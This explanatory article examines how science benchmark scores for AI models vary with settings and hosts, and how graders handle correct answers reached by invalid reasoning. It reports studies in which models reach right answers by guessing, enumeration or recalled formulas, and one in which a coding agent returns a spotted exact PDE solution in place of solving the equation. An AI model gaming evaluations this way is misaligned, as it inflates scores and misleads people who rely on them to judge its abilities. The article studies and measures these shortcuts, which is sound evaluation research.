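The amount of reasoning a model does before answering can also change its score. In December 2025, Inspect Evals recorded 65.2% for GPT-5.1 on GPQA Diamond, although Epoch AI had measured 84.5% for the older GPT-5. GPT-5.1 finished the test in about two minutes and probably did little or no reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro took 70 minutes and scored 92.9%.

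These are the scores behind Epoch AI's comparison of reported GPQA Diamond results with its own runs:

| Model | Reported | Epoch AI's run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
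| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

The figure reported for Mistral Large comes from an outside tester. Six of the seven scores that developers reported themselves are higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven are 1.1 points higher on average. At least six of seven would be higher by chance about 6% of the time, so this is only a hint that developers pick slightly favourable settings.

None of the differences was significant in Epoch AI's test, but its standard errors seem to include the noise from the choice of questions, which is the same for both scores. Some of these small gaps might be significant in a test based only on the variation between runs, but they would still be far too small to change anyone's view of a model.

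Open models add another source of error, because testers often rent them from hosting companies. When Epoch AI ran the same open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, the scores differed for every model. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off responses, and others allowed shorter outputs than they advertised. One host never received the setting for reasoning effort, so gpt-oss performed the same at low, medium and high effort. Epoch AI counted persistent connection errors as wrong answers in this experiment, but avoids doing so in its published scores.

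Even with every setting fixed, a model's answers vary from run to run. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), gpt-oss answered 3,600 SuperGPQA questions 80 times each at high effort, with an average accuracy of 45%. It was right every time on 341 questions and never right on 650. On the other 2,609 (72%), whether it answered correctly in a single run would depend partly on luck.

The 650 questions that gpt-oss got wrong on all 80 attempts are the more surprising result. With about ten options per question, that many blind guesses would almost certainly include the right answer at least once. On those questions, gpt-oss must be consistently biased toward wrong options, or the answer key is wrong.

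## Correct answers reached by invalid reasoning

A model can answer science benchmark questions correctly without reasoning about the science, for example by ruling out listed options or recalling a worked solution. Critics therefore argue that answer-only scores, which people usually read as evidence of scientific reasoning, overstate what models can do.

Correct answers reached by invalid reasoning make a benchmark score overstate a model's ability only if they are common enough to change the score and occur on problems the model couldn't solve properly. If a model guesses an answer that it could have derived, the score still reflects its ability.

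GPT-3 gave faulty explanations for some of its correct ScienceQA answers, but it wrote them after answering, so they don't show how it reached those answers. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger models on mathematics, physics and chemistry problems and told them to show their full reasoning before the final answer.

### What counts as solution hacking

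Ren and colleagues use the term solution hacking for a solution that reaches the correct answer but, at an essential step, puts a shortcut in place of the reasoning the problem was meant to test. They apply three tests:

- The shortcut has to replace an essential step. Guessing a minor intermediate value doesn't count.
- It has to bypass the skill that the problem tests. A valid method that differs from the reference solution doesn't count.
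- The solution has to leave the answer unproven. For example, it may show that a candidate fits some of the conditions without ruling out other candidates.

They sort the shortcuts by strategy:

- **Numerical search:** closing in on the answer by repeated calculation when the problem calls for a derivation.
- **Enumeration:** trying candidates one by one and stopping at the first that fits.
- **Pattern guessing:** working out a few small cases and assuming that the pattern continues.
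- **Formula guessing:** writing down a plausible formula and checking or fitting it.
- **Answer guessing:** proposing an answer, often from memory, and checking only that it is consistent with the question.

A residual category includes solutions that quietly drop a condition and solve an easier problem.

One physics problem asks for the shape of a hanging elastic rope whose natural length is zero. The model got stuck on the tension, remembered that the answer is a parabola, and added a two-line justification. The derivation it skipped is short. Let m be the mass of rope between one end and a point at position (x, y). The tension is proportional to the stretch, so its components are K dx/dm and K dy/dm, where K is a constant. The horizontal component is the same everywhere, and the vertical component has to support the rope's weight:

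K d²x/dm² = 0 and K d²y/dm² = g

Since x grows in proportion to m and y grows with m², the curve is a parabola. The model got full credit without doing any part of this derivation.

Ren and colleagues' main example is less convincing. The task is to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality, and multiplied sequences of primes until one product matched. They count this as a hack because the search replaces a number-theoretic derivation.

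However, every whole number has only one prime factorisation, so six primes that multiply to the given number must be the answer. Finding them proves the answer is correct, so the solution does not seem to meet the third test for a hack. Ren and colleagues accept candidate testing when it is an accepted method and the check is conclusive. Many mathematicians would give this solution full marks.

Borderline cases like this are hard to avoid because the definition depends on a step's purpose, not on the technique. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the same enumeration can count as legitimate in one problem and as a hack in another.

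### How the study measured it

Ren and colleagues first took 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, divided almost equally between mathematics, physics and chemistry. Twenty-one specialists with PhDs labelled the solutions as hacked or clean without knowing which model had written them. Each solution had one labeller, who later reviewed their own labels.

The team used 180 of these solutions to refine a judge and kept 120 to test it. The judge is a majority vote of the same three models. It receives the problem and the solution but not the reference answer. No model judges its own work, so a solution by one of the three counts as hacked only if both of the others classify it that way.

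The judge then reviewed 3,528 solutions that eleven models generated for contest problems and questions from Humanity's Last Exam. A separate set of easy problems came from SciBench and the lower levels of the mathematics benchmark MATH.

| Problems | All subjects | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Strongest current models only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2.2% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
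| Contest | 28.3% | 38.3% | 15.9% | 32.5% | 16.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 37.4% | 41.3% | 26.9% | 39.4% | 26.3% |

The table gives the share of solutions in which the judge found a shortcut. The share rises with difficulty, partly because weaker models were tested only on the harder sets. The last column removes this effect by counting only the newest strong version from each model family.

These percentages also include shortcuts that led to wrong answers, although the definition of solution hacking requires a correct one.

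On the easy set, leading models answered 89.1% of the problems correctly (99.5% in mathematics, 90.5% in physics and 77.5% in chemistry). The physics and chemistry problems must come from SciBench, where the best score in the original tests was 43.22%. Errors in SciBench's reference answers may explain some of the remaining misses.

Difficulty doesn't fully explain how often models take shortcuts. PHYBench is one of the hardest sets but had the lowest shortcut rate, 16%, while the mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam had the highest, 42%. Ren and colleagues suggest, without claiming proof, that PHYBench's rate is lower because it asks for formulas, which are harder to find by trial than a whole number.

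The most common shortcut also varies by subject. About a quarter of the flagged mathematics solutions used numerical search, enumeration or pattern guessing, compared with 4% in physics and 6% in chemistry. Formula guessing made up 66% of the physics cases, and answer guessing made up 60% of the chemistry cases. These shares are rough, because specialists and an earlier version of the judge agreed on the strategy for only 48% of the solutions they both flagged.

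### Derivation-adjusted accuracy

To see how much shortcuts inflate a score, Ren and colleagues compute derivation-adjusted accuracy, the share of problems that a model answers correctly without solution hacking. It is the ordinary accuracy multiplied by the share of correct answers that the judge considers clean. GPT-5.5 answered 48.1% of the problems correctly, and the judge flagged 21.0% of those answers:

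48.1 × (1 − 0.21) = 38.0

| Model | Accuracy | Correct answers flagged | Derivation-adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.8% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 19.5% | 30.1% |
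| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 28.8% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

The adjustment moves GPT-5.5 from first to third, behind Kimi-K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. DeepSeek-V4-Pro drops from third to fifth.

Neither ranking is reliable among the top models. Each model answered roughly 330 problems, so two models scoring near 40% must differ by about 7.5 points before chance can be ruled out from their totals alone. The leaders are closer than that on both measures. The judging rule also favours Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, because its solutions count as hacked only if both remaining judges agree, while most other models' solutions need only two votes out of three.

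GPT-4.1 got only about 34 answers right, and the judge flagged about 15 of them, which gives the 44.1%. The adjustment lowered its score by 4.4 points, compared with 10.1 for GPT-5.5.

### Forbidding the shortcuts

A shortcut inflates the score only if the model couldn't have solved the problem without it. Ren and colleagues tested this by telling the three models that also served as judges not to take shortcuts. They wrote four versions of the instruction, each of which let the model give up if it had no rigorous solution.

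| Instruction | Accuracy | Derivation-adjusted accuracy | Correct through a shortcut | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 34.7% | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| Explain the grading rule, allow search where it is the intended method | 39.8% | 35.1% | 4.7% | 13.1% |
| List the forbidden shortcuts | 38.3% | 34.8% | 3.5% | 13.2% |
| Require proof that the answer is the only one possible | 37.6% | 34.1% | 3.5% | 16.5% |
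| Commit to a method first and label every key step as derived or guessed | 33.3% | 31.3% | 2.0% | 22.5% |

Ren and colleagues argue that derivation-adjusted accuracy would have risen if the models had been able to derive the answers they had guessed. It hardly changed with the first three instructions, so most of the lost points probably came from answers the models could not derive.

The strictest instruction cut accuracy by 8.2 points, of which 4.8 came from shortcuts and 3.4 from answers the judge had considered clean, so it also made models give up on problems they could solve. This happened mostly with Claude Opus 4.7, whose derivation-adjusted accuracy dropped from 41.2% to 33.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's barely changed.

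The results differ on easier problems. On contest mathematics, derivation-adjusted accuracy rose from 51.9% to 56.2% when the prompt required a proof, so the models replaced some of their guesses with real solutions.

Linghu and Wang (2026), in *Unmasking shortcut solutions of coding agents on partial differential equations*, found a much clearer case. They asked a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.2, to write programs that solve partial differential equations, the kind that describe heat and waves. They built the tasks by choosing a solution and calculating the problem data from it. For example, if the chosen solution is u = sin(πx) sin(πy), the equation −(∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y²) = f gives f = 2π² sin(πx) sin(πy). An agent that sees f can spot u immediately and return it without solving the equation.

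The programs passed in 1,162 of 1,450 runs, but 125 of those passes returned the exact solution instead of solving the equation. When Linghu and Wang forbade this, 107 of the same 125 runs passed by solving the equation, and the overall pass rate dropped by only 1.7 points. The original pass rate was therefore a fairly good measure of what the agent could do, although it included passes that relied on the shortcut.

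*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* reports that telling open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters that they may abstain had almost no effect, and attributes the difference from Ren and colleagues' results to the strength of the models.

### Are the measured rates too low?

Ren and colleagues call all their rates lower bounds because their judge produces more false negatives than false positives. Among the labelled solutions, it caught 63 of the 103 cases that specialists had confirmed (61%) and wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 clean solutions (17%). Its detection rate was lowest in chemistry, at 44%.

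But this argument depends on how common hacking is. If a share p of solutions are really hacked and the judge's error rates stay the same, the measured rate is

0.612p + 0.168(1 − p)

The share of solutions the judge flags equals the share actually hacked, p, when p is about 30%. Above that level the judge under-counts, and below it the judge over-counts because there are more clean solutions to flag by mistake. If 10% of solutions were hacked, the judge would flag 21%.

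| Solutions | Judge's rate | True rate, if the error rates carry over |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.4% | 98% |
| All eleven models | 33.2% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22.0% | 12% |
| Kimi-K3 | 12.3% | below zero |

So the overall rate may be a lower bound, while the rate for a strong model like GPT-5.5 could be nearly twice the true one. The judge's error rates cannot be the same for every model, because that would imply a rate below zero. The judge also flagged only 2.2% of the solutions to the easy problems, which again shows that its error rates vary.

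The 17% is probably too high for ordinary solutions. Ren and colleagues deliberately filled their labelled set with solutions that an earlier judge had flagged, so its clean solutions look more suspicious than average. The same choice probably makes the 61% too high, because the hacks in the set are easier to spot.

In an appendix, they correct for this by estimating how many of the solutions that the earlier judge flagged, and how many of those it passed, contain hacks. For the three strongest models that the specialists labelled, this raises the rate from about 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry. This is a better argument for a lower bound, but the correction relies heavily on a few specialists finding hacks in solutions that the judge had passed. If the specialists were too strict, the correction would be too large.

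Each solution has only one label, so nobody can tell how often two specialists would agree. The judge agreed with the specialists on 75.4% of solutions, but a judge that called every solution clean would have agreed on 65%.

Linghu and Wang's results are another reason for caution. They gave two expert reviewers 90 programs that were hard to follow, and both reviewers classed 42 of them as invalid. Linghu and Wang ran the programs on changed data and found that none returned a disguised copy of the exact solution. All 42 solved an equation, though some worked only for problems with a similar structure.

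Model judges probably also fail to catch invalid reasoning that reaches a correct answer. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), a classifier that used a judge model's internal activity could tell valid from invalid reasoning about 89% of the time, but its accuracy fell below 50% when the reasoning was invalid and the answer was right.

Judges also have to work through the science themselves. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a model identified a thallium salt by remembering thallium sulfate and checking that it contains 81% metal by mass. It never calculated the figures for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%). A judge that doesn't calculate them either may accept the single check as a proper identification.

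The specialists labelled solutions by only three models, so the judge's error rates for the other eight are unknown. The study also doesn't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. In a separate comparison of earlier versions, the rate fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% between Gemini 2.5 and 3.1. It fell from 50.3% to 20.4% between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, but rose to 35.2% with Opus 4.8.

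Ren and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that training is partly responsible. When developers reward a model for matching the reference answer, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a valid derivation and a larger one than giving up.

### Grading the steps

Step-level scoring tries to measure the reasoning directly. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *PhysReason*, do this with 1,200 physics problems from entrance exams and competitions. In one, a ball of mass m on a string of length L swings down, hits an identical ball at speed v and sticks to it. The questions ask for the height of release, the tension just before the collision and the energy lost. The reference solution has four steps:

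| Step | Law | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conservation of energy | mgH = ½mv² | H = v²/2g |
| 2 | Newton's second law | F − mg = mv²/L | F = mg + mv²/L |
| 3 | Conservation of momentum | mv = 2mv′ | v′ = v/2 |
| 4 | Loss of mechanical energy | ΔE = ½mv² − ½(2m)v′² | ΔE = mv²/4 |

A language model searches the response for the part that corresponds to each step. It gives half a mark for the formula and half for the result, and the score is the average over the steps.

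Suppose a model does everything correctly except the last calculation, so its value for the energy loss is wrong. Marked step by step, it gets 3.5 out of 4, or 87.5%. PhysReason's answer-level score weights each answer by the length of its reference solution. The energy loss takes two of the four steps, so the same response would get 50%. A benchmark that requires every answer to be right would give it zero.

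Step-level scoring can also lower the mark of a perfect solution. A physicist may know that when two bodies collide and stick, the energy lost is half the reduced mass times v². The reduced mass here is m/2, so the energy lost is mv²/4. This solution never calculates the speed after the collision, so a strict grader would mark step 3 as missing and give it 75%.

PhysReason's grader also looks for the first step that loses marks and classifies the error. In one problem, a car travelling at 10 metres per second brakes to a stop in 20 metres for a line of children crossing the road. The road is 6 metres wide, the line is 6 metres long, and the children walk at 0.5 metres per second. The model correctly found a braking time of 4 seconds, then divided the width of the road by the walking speed and got 12 seconds. It ignored the length of the line, and the children actually need 24 seconds to clear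 the road. A score based only on the final answer would not show which step was wrong.

Zhang and colleagues annotated 1,000 responses by hand to check the method. The better version of their grader located the first error 98% of the time, compared with 33% to 38% for a model given just the response and the reference solution.

PhysReason's step scores are higher than its answer scores because models earn marks for steps in problems they get wrong. The *PhysReason* project page lists Qwen2-VL-72B's scores on the knowledge questions as 41.92% for answers and 62.47% for steps.

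#### Grading the model's own derivation

Xu and colleagues avoid penalising unusual methods in PhysElite, the set of Olympiad-level problems, by grading the steps in the model's own response instead of matching the response to the reference solution. Three judge models each divide the response into steps and mark every step as correct, partly correct or wrong, and the score is the average.

All 18 models scored higher on steps than on answers, as did the students, who scored 65.2% on steps and 48.5% on answers. Grok 4.2 leads on answers with 33.7%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 28.1%, but Claude leads on steps, 49.6% to 47.6%.

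An average over steps gives credit for partly correct work, so it is a poor measure of whether correct answers had sound derivations. Xu and colleagues also report that Grok 4.2 had a fully correct derivation on only 21.8% of the problems. Its accuracy was 33.7%, so at least 11.9 percentage points of that, or about a third of its correct answers, came with a step that lost marks.

Some of those flaws may be trivial. Ren and colleagues ran a step checker on 226 solutions with correct answers, and it flagged 53% of the clean ones for small slips. It also passed 14.7% of the hacked ones, which used shortcuts, because every step in a shortcut can be correct. For example, a numerical search can be free of errors and still skip the analysis that the problem was written to test.

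The steps also show where models fail. The first step goes wrong most often in optics and least often in thermodynamics, and the gap averages more than 20 points for the top eight closed models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model, made its first error in the first step 96.8% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 got further, and in up to 7.8% of its failures only the last step was wrong, usually because of a mistake in a sign, a substitution or the final simplification.

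#### Testing each step separately

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Classroom Final Exam*, use the steps of a solution to find out why a model fails. Their benchmark, CFE-Bench, has 449 problems from university courses, with solutions by the instructors. A language model split each solution into small questions with checkable answers, and human annotators reviewed the questions.

The team then asked Gemini 3 Flash the small questions from the problems it had failed, one at a time, each with the earlier questions and answers supplied. It got about 80% to 90% of them right, so it had most of the skills needed for problems on which its answer-only score was zero.

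Small error rates compound over many steps, however. The failed text problems have about 11 steps on average, and a model that gets each step right 85% of the time would complete 11 independent steps correctly only 17% of the time.

Giving the model correct intermediate answers helped it reach the final answer much more than giving it the questions alone. Sometimes a single intermediate answer helped almost as much as a long list of questions. Gao and colleagues conclude that the model could identify what to work out but couldn't reliably get the values right and carry them forward. Some of the gain is inevitable, though, since an answer from late in the solution is often close to the final answer.

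#### Passing penalties down the chain

The harshest step-level marks come from Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?*, who test models on 696 engineering problems with diagrams. The model has to write its solution in eight labelled stages:

1. Describing the problem
2. Stating assumptions
3. Reading the diagram
4. Choosing equations
5. Reasoning through the solution
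6. Doing the algebra
7. Interpreting the result physically
8. Giving the final answer

Each stage starts with 10 marks and loses 2, 4, 7 or 10 for each error, depending on its severity. The grader then multiplies each stage's mark by the average mark of the stages it depends on and divides by 10. If the equations get 5 and the algebra that depends on them gets 8, the algebra's final mark is 4.

When a model judge marked all eight stages at once, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 8.0 out of 10. Under the full procedure, it got 2.87. Wasiq and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the leniency of the single judge, but their stage-by-stage figures suggest another explanation:

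| Method | Average mark |
|---|---|
| One judge marks all stages together | 8.0 |
| A separate judge call for each stage | 7.15 |
| Penalties passed on to later stages | 4.94 |
| Further deductions for the whole solution | 2.87 |

Judging the stages separately lowered the mark by less than one point. The other 4.3 points came from how the procedure combines the marks. Passing penalties down a chain has a large effect even on good work. If eight stages formed a single chain and each got 8 out of 10, the average would drop to 4.2. The final deductions are for missing parts, physically impossible results and wordiness, though wordiness has little to do with engineering.

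The result also depends on the judge. The 2.87 comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, while Qwen3-VL-32B gave the same solutions 0.95.

Wasiq and colleagues report a correlation of 0.975 between their procedure's marks and those of human evaluators. But there were only nine evaluators, who each rated four questions, and they could see the procedure's marks while rating, which makes agreement much more likely.

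### The case for marking only the answer

Checking only a final number or formula against the reference takes a short script or one call to a model, while Wasiq and colleagues' procedure needs 11 calls for each solution. Researchers often ignore annotated steps even when they are available. *TIRE* (2026) uses the 541 PhysReason problems with no diagram and a single final answer, and a language model grades only that answer. *Scientific Logicality Enriched Methodology for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also uses PhysReason, with a judge that returns one letter for correct or incorrect.

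A script gives the same verdict every time, but model judges disagree about what counts as a shortcut. On the same 300 solutions, Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 25.8% and GPT-5.2 flagged 46.4%. Step scores also depend on what the grader compares. *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Reasoning Capabilities in Foundation Models* (de Curtò, de Zarzà and colleagues, 2025) scored steps by the similarity of their text, and for DeepSeek-R1 these scores correlated only weakly with its final answers (r = 0.249).

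Reading more of a solution can make a grader less accurate. Gao and colleagues had specialists mark 305 responses and compared three automatic methods with the specialists' marks. A judge that compared the full response with the full reference solution was right 89.7% of the time and accepted about 20 wrong responses. When the judge extracted and compared only the final values, it was right 98.0% of the time and accepted about one wrong response.

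Finally, answer-only scoring accepts any valid method. A physicist who uses the reduced mass gets full marks, and so does a model that finds a new derivation. A grader that follows a reference solution has to decide whether an unfamiliar step is a valid alternative or a gap in the reasoning, which may take more expertise than solving the problem.

Benchmark builders can keep these advantages and still make shortcuts less rewarding. They can ask for formulas, as PHYBench does, or test a function on many inputs, as TPBench does. Linghu and Wang set 32 tasks whose equations have no simple exact solution that an agent could recover. Two coding agents wrote 128 programs for these tasks, and all of the programs solved the equation numerically.

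Some shortcuts are also a normal part of science. Engineers search for numerical answers, and physicists guess the form of a law from its units. But researchers have no answer key, so they need a derivation or an experiment to find out whether a guess is right, while a correct guess on a benchmark earns the point without either.
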